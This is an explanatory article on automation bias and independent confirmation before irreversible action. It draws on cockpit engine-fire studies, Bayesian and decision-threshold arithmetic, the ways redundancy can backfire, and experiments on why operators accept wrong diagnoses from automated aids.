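# Automation bias and independent confirmation before irreversible action on a classifier's output

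## What is automation bias, and what counts as independent confirmation?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists who studied airline pilots named it in the 1990s, and researchers now apply the term to doctors, soldiers and others who work with classifiers. The bias does the most harm when nobody can undo the next step. A common safeguard is independent confirmation, in which a second check that doesn't have the same faults must support the first before anyone takes that step.

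### A fire warning in the cockpit

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which researchers showed pilots a message reporting a fire in one engine. The message appeared on the engine indication and crew alerting system, a display that combines engine readings and warnings. The researchers had already reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The crew should shut down an engine that is on fire, but if the message is false, they lose a healthy engine that they may not be able to restart before landing.

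The warning system is a classifier, which means it assigns cases to categories. In this case, it labels an engine "fire" or "no fire". Radar software that labels an aircraft friendly or hostile is also a classifier, and so is a face recognition program that matches a photograph to a suspect. The engine detector uses heat sensors and the face recognition program uses AI, but both give a person a label to act on.

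A classifier can raise a false alarm, reporting something that is not there, or miss something that is. Engine fire detectors make both errors. TU Graz, an Austrian university, describes fire warning systems as prone to false alarms. The US Air Force Aero Propulsion Laboratory (1972) tabulated false warnings and missed fires in military aircraft, with the consequences of each.

Commission errors and omission errors are mistakes made by the person using the classifier. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, people commit a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down a sound engine because of a warning message, without reading five other indicators. A false alarm need not lead to a commission error, since a pilot who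 checks the other indicators can catch it. People commit an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of automation bias took shape at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where the psychologist Kathleen Mosier worked with Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago. Besides holding a course, cockpit computers by then calculated fuel-efficient paths, diagnosed malfunctions, and recommended or carried out decisions, as Mosier, Skitka and colleagues noted in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996). Airlines and regulators had introduced these aids largely to reduce human error. Skitka worried that the aids would remove some errors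 but create new ones.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines the term as omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers the cause of the errors as well as the errors themselves. The person uses the machine's cue as a mental shortcut (a heuristic) instead of looking for other information. The shortcut usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right. A pilot who obeys a true fire warning without checking the other indicators has the same habit as one who obeys a false warning, but nobody will notice the habit when the warning is true.

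Acting wrongly on a wrong output shows automation bias only if the person also had access to contrary evidence, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026). For example, a pilot shows the bias by following a faulty navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if there was nothing to contradict the instruction.

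What counts as access is harder to settle. Jovchevski and colleagues count information that a person with the expertise the role requires could, with effort, recognize as contradicting the machine. They exclude evidence in the system that the person could reach only with unreasonable effort, for instance because of the workload or a badly designed display. So if an employer allows an operator a few seconds per case, the resulting errors may be due more to that time limit than to the operator's bias. Cases of poor training are hard to classify, because a pilot who was never taught to read a gauge properly has the evidence in view but may be unable to use it. According to SKYbrary's *Airplane Turbofan Engine Operation and Malfunctions*, an instruction text for flight crews, engine malfunctions are so rare and so hard to simulate that many crews have felt unprepared to diagnose them.

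Complacency is easily confused with automation bias. In the usual definition, which Jovchevski and colleagues take from the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, complacency is poorer detection of a system's malfunctions when automation is running than when a person has manual control. It concerns monitoring, as when a pilot on a quiet flight stops scanning the instruments because the autopilot has never caused trouble. Automation bias concerns the decision the pilot makes when he treats a cue, or the absence of one, as enough to decide what to do. The two overlap almost completely in an omission error.

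Skitka used "complacency" more broadly, for a general slackness that would appear with or without a computer, and proposed a way to distinguish it from automation bias. Two groups try to detect the same events, but only one group has an automated aid. If slackness is the only cause, both groups should miss about the same number of events, so a higher number of misses in the group with the aid suggests that the aid is part of the cause.

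The term is now used for AI as well as cockpits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to people who rely too heavily on AI systems, and describes harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Two pilots can make the same commission error in different ways. One sees the fire message and shuts the engine down without checking anything else. The other checks the remaining indicators, finds them all normal, and shuts the engine down anyway, assuming the computer must have detected something. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first error weak automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, and regard it as a form of negligence. They call the second strong automation bias, in which people know of the contrary evidence and act against it. They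 regard this as deference, because the person treats the machine's judgment as more authoritative than the evidence and their own assessment of it.

Skitka had raised much the same question earlier, asking whether people who make commission errors fail to seek other information or notice it and discount it. Some cases fit neither description well. For example, a pilot can look at a normal temperature reading without taking in what it means.

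A confirmation rule that tells pilots to check the other indicators is aimed at weak automation bias. By itself, it does not help a pilot who checks them, finds that they contradict the message, and still believes the message.

It is debatable whether strong automation bias is a bias at all, since deferring to a machine that is usually right may be sensible when the person is unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks they cannot verify. But they argue that trust is well placed when it matches what the system can actually do, regardless of the person's self-confidence. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't very confident. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's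 data contain too few gig workers, but defers to it anyway because it has generally been accurate. They say the officer's decision was biased if it turns out to be wrong.

The example is persuasive because the officer knew of a specific gap in the data that was relevant to this applicant. The bad outcome is only weak evidence that the officer trusted the system too much, since anyone who follows a highly reliable system will sometimes make a mistake by doing so.

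People also follow machines for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of doctors who risk being flagged as overprescribers if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system. A doctor may follow the system because of this risk, even while thinking it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish this incentive problem from automation bias.

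The opposite error is to reject good automated advice. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to discount, avoid or override a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human judgment. An older term, disuse, means failing to use reliable automation because one doesn't trust it. A pilot who ignores a real fire warning after several false ones has made this error. Any rule that teaches people to doubt a classifier risks encouraging the same error.

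### When an action is irreversible

An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its harm after discovering the mistake. Firing a missile is a clear example. Most actions fall somewhere between fully reversible and irreversible, and the steps in responding to an engine fire cover much of that range.

The first steps in responding to an engine fire warning are easy to reverse. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a crew that saw fire lights shortly after takeoff and completed only the first two items of the emergency checklist, switching off the autothrottle and bringing the throttle to idle, before stopping to brief the flight attendants. An engine at idle is still running, and the crew can push the throttle forward again. Shutting the engine down is harder to reverse, because a restart takes time and may fail. Once the crew discharges the extinguisher bottles, they cannot refill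 them in flight. The *Safety Recommendation* from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, concerns an incident in which a crew emptied both bottles into an engine that was not on fire. If that engine had caught fire later in the flight, the crew would have had nothing left to put it out.

How reversible an action is depends on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored only if another copy exists. Police can release someone they arrested by mistake, but they cannot undo the night that person spent in a cell. Timing also matters, because a mistake that could have been reversed within a minute may be permanent by the time anyone finds it.

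Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The FAA describes the unfinished checklist as a failure, and in the Australian document it warns that the crew must shut down an engine when hot gas burns through its casing. Anyone setting a confirmation rule therefore has to weigh the harm of acting on a false alarm against the harm of delay when the alarm is true.

### What makes a confirmation independent

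An independent confirmation is a second check that could have come back negative and whose errors do not share a cause with the first check's errors.

A check can confirm a warning only if it could have come back negative. Clicking "yes" in an "are you sure?" box produces no new evidence about the engine. A less obvious failure would be a crew that discharges an extinguisher and then watches the warning light to learn whether there was a fire. If the light goes out, they conclude that they have put the fire out, and if it stays on, they conclude that the fire is still burning. Neither result could show them that there had never been a fire, so the light cannot confirm that there was one.

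A second check on an engine fire warning is independent if, when there is no fire, a false first warning does not make the second check more likely to be false too. Otherwise, the two checks are open to a shared-cause error. For example, a second look at the same screen can catch a pilot's misreading but not a fault in the sensor behind the screen, because both looks rely on that sensor. A reading from a different sensor, or a flight attendant's view of the engine through a cabin window, does not rely on it.

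Having two sensors does not guarantee independent confirmation, because independence has to be judged against a particular kind of mistake. Engine fire detection systems, for example, contain redundant sensing loops inside the same fire zone. According to the FAA's comments in the Australian document, current systems cannot always distinguish a fire from a leaking air duct or damaged wiring, and designers bias the logic so that damage to the loops produces a fire indication. A hot air leak that heats one loop may well heat the other. The second loop therefore protects well against missing a fire because one loop is broken, but poorly against a false alarm caused by a leak.

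The shared cause can also be people's training. The FAA describes another crew that mistook an illuminated ignition light for a sign of engine failure. In training, they had seen that light only during an engine failure. Two pilots with that training could have checked the light separately, agreed, and both been wrong.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) provides two terms for the difference between agreement and truth. Coherence means that the cockpit displays are consistent with each other and with what should be present in the situation. Correspondence means that a judgment matches the outside world. Mosier's best-known example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, where "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Rereading the setting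 would only have shown "-33" again. Checking the active mode, or how fast the altimeter was unwinding, could have exposed the mistake.

Mosier still sees value in comparing displays, because a pilot flying in cloud may have only the instruments to go on. She argues that consistency among them is then the main route to an accurate judgment. This is sound as long as the instruments draw on separate sources, since agreement among instruments that all repeat one source adds no confirmation.

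### Who checks whom

The same two tests apply whether people or machines do the checking, but the likely shared cause differs.

- A person checks a machine, as when a pilot checks a fire warning or a detective checks a face match. The machine's answer can itself become the shared cause if the person sees it first and then looks for evidence that fits.
- A machine checks a person, as when prescribing software warns a doctor about a dose. If the doctor has entered the wrong body weight, the doctor's calculation and the software's check both rest on it.
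- A machine checks a machine, as when a second AI model reviews a deletion proposed by an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions through software tools. If the reviewing model reads only the agent's own account of which files are unused, it has no way to discover that the account is wrong. Even with access to the files themselves, two models with similar training may misjudge them in the same way.

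## How much does a second check add, and when is it worth the wait?

A classifier with low error rates can still produce mostly false alerts if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a system examines a million cases, of which 1,000 are real threats and 999,000 are harmless. It detects 95% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless cases. That gives 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 8.7% of the alerts are correct.

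The same system's alerts would be correct much more often where threats are common. If 1 case in 10 were a threat, the system would produce 95,000 true alerts and 9,000 false ones, so about 91% of its alerts would be correct. An operator who knows only the two error rates therefore can't tell how far to trust an alert.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of cases on each side. Before any alert, the odds that a case is a threat are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence: how many times more likely the result is when the threat is real than when it is not. For an alert from this system, the likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. The rule is then a single multiplication:

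odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Here, the new odds are 95 to 999. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 95 / 1,094, or 8.7%. The alert is strong evidence because it makes a threat about 87 times as probable as before. The probability is still low because it started at 0.1%.

A check that comes back positive whether the alert is true or false, such as clicking "yes" in an "are you sure?" box, has a likelihood ratio of 1. It confirms all 950 true alerts and all 9,990 false ones, so a confirmed alert is still correct 8.7% of the time.

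### What an independent check adds, and what it costs

A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first system's, confirms 95% of the 950 true alerts, leaving 902, and 1% of the 9,990 false alerts, leaving 100. About 90% of the alerts that pass both checks are therefore correct. Multiplying the odds of 95 to 999 by another 95 gives the same result, 9,025 to 999.

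Two good checks will often agree because both respond to real threats. Their error rates can still be multiplied as long as their errors, both misses and false alarms, are independent.

Some real threats fail the second check. Requiring both checks to agree lowers detection from 95% to about 90%, and the number of threats that nobody acts on rises from 50 to about 98. Acting when either check gives an alert raises detection to 99.75%, but false alarms almost double to 19,880, and fewer than 5% of the alerts are correct. A second check can therefore reduce false alarms or misses, depending on how the results are combined, but neither of these simple rules reduces both.

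### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose half of the first system's false alarms come from a cause that also triggers the second check, as when a hot air leak heats both sensing loops around an engine. The second check confirms all 4,995 of these, plus 1% of the other 4,995, or about 50. The number of confirmed true alerts stays at 902, but the number of confirmed false alarms rises to about 5,045, so the share of confirmed alerts that are correct falls from 90% to about 15%.

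The second check still confirms 95% of the true alerts, but it also confirms 50.5% of the false ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.9 instead of 95.

| Checks that agree | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system only | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Two, fully independent | 902 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Two, with 1% of the first system's false alarms shared | 902 | 199 | 81.9% |
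| Two, with 10% shared | 902 | 1,089 | 45.3% |
| Two, with 50% shared | 902 | 5,045 | 15.2% |
| Three, all open to the same 50% shared cause | 857 | 4,995 | 14.6% |
| Three, with the third free of the shared cause | 857 | 50 | 94.4% |

Independence matters more than the number of checks. A third check exposed to the same cause of false alarms makes the result slightly worse, because it removes almost no false alarms and rejects another 45 real threats. If the third check isn't exposed to that cause, it raises the figure to 94%. If even one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, more than half of the doubly confirmed alerts are wrong.

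### Separate systems often fail together

Engineers have long multiplied the failure probabilities of independent parts, as one can with independent checks. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, two have a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that this lets manufacturers claim far higher reliability than they could demonstrate in a laboratory. The claim holds only if the failures are independent, and Downer gives several cases in which they were not. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1996, a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket received a number too large for it to handle, shut down, and passed control to an identical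 backup, which shut down milliseconds later for the same reason.

Using a different design for the second check helps, but less than it would if the two designs failed independently. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which used 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each program was a classifier that had to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Every program succeeded on more than 99% of a million tests, but two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

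Some of the shared faults were errors of reasoning. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may just be harder than others, so people working separately still make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame. They also warned that the result came from a single application and did not show that multiple versions are useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs and again found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures.

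One way to make the checks' errors less alike is to give them different inputs. Downer calls this functional diversity and gives the example of aircraft that measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning. This is better than having two programs process the same radar return, though a violent storm could still disturb several instruments at once.

It is hard to prove that two checks are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Tests could show how often two versions fail together, but nobody can run enough of them to see joint failures that are meant to be extremely rare. A designer who writes "90%" next to a double confirmation has therefore often assumed independence without measuring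 it.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 90% or 15% is high enough depends on the harm of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H_false the harm of acting when it is not, and H_miss the harm of failing to act when it is. Acting carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × H_false. Not acting carries an expected harm of p × H_miss. Acting is better when

p × H_miss > (1 − p) × H_false

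Adding p × H_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two harms gives the threshold:

p > H_false / (H_false + H_miss)

If wrongful action is five times as bad as wrongful inaction, the threshold for acting is 5/6, or about 83%. A single alert, at 8.7%, is far below it, and two independent checks, at 90%, are above it. Two checks with the shared cause reach only 15%, even though the operator sees the same two positive results. For two checks to pass the threshold, the shared cause must account for less than about 0.8% of the first system's false alarms, or roughly 81 out of 9,990.

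Medicine has used this threshold for decades. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised a version of it for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their version as the same formula, 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

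The formula's result depends on the harms people put into it. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds have often differed greatly from the calculated ones. One possible reason is that the basic model gives the harms and benefits of treatment equal weight, while patients and doctors may not. For a missile crew, weighing the killing of an airliner's passengers against the loss of a ship takes a moral judgment that can't be calculated, but the formula can show how much the threshold depends on it. If wrongful action is ten times as bad as wrongful inaction, the threshold rises to 91%, and even two fully independent checks fall just short. The threshold drops to under 5% if wrongful inaction is 20 times as bad, and then a single alert is enough.

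### When a check can change the decision

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected result of choosing after an answer arrives, minus the expected result of choosing now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should pause to ask a question, traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which should keep asking questions only while the gain outweighs the burden of asking.

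A check is useless if no result would change what the person does, however much uncertainty it removes. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this to medical tests by setting two limits on the probability of disease. The doctor should test only when the probability lies between them. Below the lower limit, the doctor should withhold treatment because even a positive test wouldn't justify it, and above the upper limit, the doctor should treat because even a negative test wouldn't justify holding back.

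In the running example, where wrongful action is five times as bad and checking carries no penalty, an independent check is worth making if the alert is between about 5% and 99% likely to be correct. An alert at 8.7% is within that range. For the check with the shared cause, the lower limit rises to about 73%, so checking the same alert has no value because neither result would justify acting.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that as the harm of a mistake grows, the best choice can move from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check. In their example, an AI agent has stored a customer's address for 60 days. It should send a parcel of routine documents without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending a valuable item, and not send the item if it can't confirm. Declining without a check can be best because an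 imperfect check can raise the odds that acting is right by only a limited amount. In the running example, two independent confirmations give odds of about 9 to 1 that acting is right. If wrongful action is more than nine times as bad as wrongful inaction, the second check cannot justify acting, and the operator should get better evidence or not act.

### When the check is worth the delay

Confirmation is worth the wait when it prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. The totals below count one wrongful inaction as 1 unit of harm and one wrongful action as 5. They cover a million cases and ignore any delay. They also leave out the 50 threats that the first system never reports, since the harm from those is the same under every policy.

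| Policy | Wrongful actions | Threats missed after an alert | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert | 9,990 | 0 | 49,950 |
| Ignore every alert | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Act if an independent check agrees | 100 | 48 | 547 |
| Act if a check with the shared cause agrees | 5,045 | 48 | 25,272 |

Without an independent check, the best policy is to ignore every alert. Adding the check reduces total harm by about 403 units compared with that policy, so it is worthwhile only if the delay adds less harm than that. If a tenth of the harm in the 902 confirmed cases occurs while the operator waits, the delay adds about 90 units and the check is still well worth making. If almost half of the harm occurs during the wait, the delay cancels the check's benefit.

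The check with the shared cause halves the total harm compared with acting on every alert, but it leads to far more harm than ignoring every alert. An organization whose staff show strong automation bias could therefore introduce a poor second check and see wrongful actions fall, even though 85% of the alerts it acts on are wrong.

Suppose instead that missing a threat is 20 times as bad as acting wrongly, as it might be for a ship that expects an attack. If one wrongful action counts as 1 unit of harm, acting on every alert causes 9,990 units. An independent check reduces this to about 1,050 if the result comes at once. The check is still valuable, this time because a negative result can stop a mistaken action. Even the check with the shared cause would help, reducing the total to about 5,995. But if the attack comes before the result, waiting causes 19,000 units of harm, and acting on the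 first alert is better. In 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark before its crew had fired in its defense.

Even an excellent check is no help if it takes four minutes and the decision must be made in three. A faster check, or one started earlier, may solve this.

### Why irreversibility raises the value of waiting

If people can undo a mistaken action, most of the harm of a false alarm disappears, so H_false is small and the threshold is low. It then makes sense to act first and check afterwards. The threshold is higher for an irreversible action because H_false includes all the harm that follows.

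Economists also count the value of keeping a choice open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, credits the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Its example is a forest that could be cleared for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest is not. Clearing the forest is irreversible, so only preserving it now leaves both options open. In the chapter's numbers, clearing the forest after waiting is worth 140, while preserving it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be less valuable. Someone who waits to learn the forest's value can choose the better option in either case, and quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to do so.

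Firing on an unconfirmed target is irreversible, while an operator who holds fire can still fire a minute later. An analysis that compares only "fire" with "never fire" omits the option of firing later with better evidence, so it makes immediate action look better than it is.

The argument has two limits, both of which the OECD recognizes. First, waiting gains nothing if no new information will arrive. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that, for a choice between acting fully and not acting at all, the option value can never exceed the value of information. Looking at the same screen for another minute provides little new information, so it has little option value. Second, waiting may itself cause irreversible damage. The OECD's example is climate change, where delay may avoid unrecoverable spending but also allows more warming, so caution doesn't automatically favor waiting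 when both choices are irreversible.

Sometimes a partial step can reduce the harm of delay while the check is under way, and leave the irreversible step for later. For example, a crew can idle an engine, a ship can turn away from an approaching aircraft, and a bank can freeze a payment without cancelling it.

### How adding checks can reduce safety

A bad second check may even do harm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in 2004 that extra safeguards can make a system more dangerous. His article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against the rush to add guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and described three ways in which redundancy can backfire.

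The first is common-mode error, in which one fault disables every component. An extra component can be the source of that fault. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster from an explosion or a total loss of power is about 2.8%. With four engines, a total loss of power is almost impossible, but more engines can explode, so the chance of disaster rises to about 3.9%. Boeing used similar reasoning, with realistic figures, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

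Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people take less care because, unlike mechanical parts, they know they have a backup and expect someone else to catch the problem. In the running example, suppose the second checker works independently but approves one alert in five without looking. The checker then confirms 912 true alerts and about 2,078 false ones, so only 31% of the confirmed alerts are correct, instead of 90%. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), design researcher Don Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. He notes that more than 100 people had reviewed the craft, yet switches had apparently been installed upside down. This is a guess, and reviewers who all relied on the same faulty drawing could have missed the error however hard they worked.

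The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they believe a backup will protect them. In an extract in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan applies this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets had supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal stood behind the first. There are other explanations for their decision, including pressure to launch on schedule, but whichever is right, the second seal gave no protection against the cold, which had stiffened both seals.

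Critics accept that these mechanisms exist but question their size. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that Sagan's results depend heavily on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, and a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness to 85% of its previous level, the force becomes much more effective as it grows and never collapses. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was right, and proposed using mock attacks to collect some. A later simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error, but its results also depend on its assumptions.

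Bunn also noted that a site with more guards can require two people to be present whenever one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe, which a very small force may be unable to do. Calculations that treat the checks as separate don't include this benefit.

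## Why do people follow a classification they could have checked?

A second check helps only if someone carries it out and takes in the result. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments in which an automated aid gives a wrong answer while the evidence against it is on the same screen or one click away. Many participants follow the aid anyway. Some never look at the evidence, and others look without registering what it shows. Few seem to recognize the contradiction and still follow the aid.

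### Gauges that were always right

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and their NASA colleague Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared the same task with and without an automated aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, which happened 100 times in all.

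Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and displayed an instruction for each. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
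| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 6.0 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The figure of 6.0 follows from the unaided students' total, since they received no instructions to follow.

On average, students without the aid missed 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. Both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness cannot explain the difference. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

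The aid still improved performance overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed.

The NASA report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, which is probably an error. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41%, so their accuracy was 59%. Aviation Today's report on the 1999 article also gives 41%, and the overall score of 88.67 is consistent only with 2.44 misses. The students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, so the two figures may have been mixed up.

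Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain these errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but students guessed 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them offload responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behavior to themselves.

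### The false engine fire

Airline pilots made the same kind of mistake when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them in 1998 with the false engine-fire message. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today, which gives no count. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

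Some people who follow a classification without checking it may believe they did check it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who remembers a high temperature reading that never appeared will honestly report having confirmed the fire, so an operator's own account is poor evidence that a check took place.

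Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change their behavior, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they went back over the results, and it may just mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists. If the two groups faced the same situation, the equipment contributed to many of the shutdowns.

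### Three routes to the same error

These results do not show whether people fail to look at the contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. Skitka tested this with written scenarios about an airliner, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and the 200 student participants could see how reliable each source was. They showed no general preference for the computer and usually followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not check, not because they discount what they find.

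The scenarios don't fully support that conclusion. The students had no other work to do, and both answers and both reliability figures were in front of them. A pilot has to find the conflicting reading, often while doing something else.

In the scenarios, students leaned towards acting when one source called for action and the other did not, sometimes even if the source calling for action was less reliable. A low threshold for shutting down a reactor makes sense when it may be overheating and could release radioactivity, though Skitka treats this preference for action as a bias. The students still leaned towards a shutdown when there was no danger to health, though less strongly. Since most alarms call for action, this preference could make people more likely to act on a false one.

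Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they accepted a wrong answer. Their participants, 56 engineering students, supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify its cause and order the right repair. All the readings they needed were available, but each stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then showed for ten seconds, so the computer could log every check.

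One group of 14 worked without help. The other three had an aid that displayed a diagnosis. For one group it also listed what to do, and for another it carried out the whole repair once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters trained and tested everyone on identifying the faults, and explicitly warned the aided groups to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong.

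Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The amount of work the aid did made no significant difference.

Only 7 of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, as one would expect if they had noticed something odd. Those who accepted the diagnosis spent no more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people had looked at the numbers without taking them in, but could not prove it from the log, because someone might also notice a contradiction and quickly dismiss it.

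A second experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested this directly. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings showed. Eleven participants had come to accept the diagnosis in three different ways.

| Route to the error | What the person did | People |
|---|---|---|
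| Incomplete checking | Did not open every necessary reading | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | Opened them all, but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting | Correctly reported the contrary evidence, but followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people who looked at the readings without taking them in reported that the nitrogen flow had been standard, when it was actually much lower. Like the pilots, they remembered what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been right. Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling their readings. The one person who discounted the evidence could not give a clear reason.

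Eleven people are too few to establish how common each route is, and the overall error rate also varies widely. In earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. But in both of these experiments, about half of those who accepted it had opened all the evidence against it. A rule that made people open every reading would not have helped them. This may partly explain why simply telling people to verify did not reduce commission errors in another of Skitka's experiments. For the same reason, a log of an operator opening the right screens is not proof that the operator confirmed anything.

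### The effect of one early failure

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid fail once, on the first fault of the session. When it failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20%). The experimenters had warned both groups that the aid was imperfect, so seeing it fail made students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than the warning alone did.

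Seeing the aid fail early also changed behavior for longer than it changed opinion. In the groups in the longer session, trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took up to 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students kept checking even as their trust returned, so measuring trust alone would have missed the lasting effect. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen a failure.

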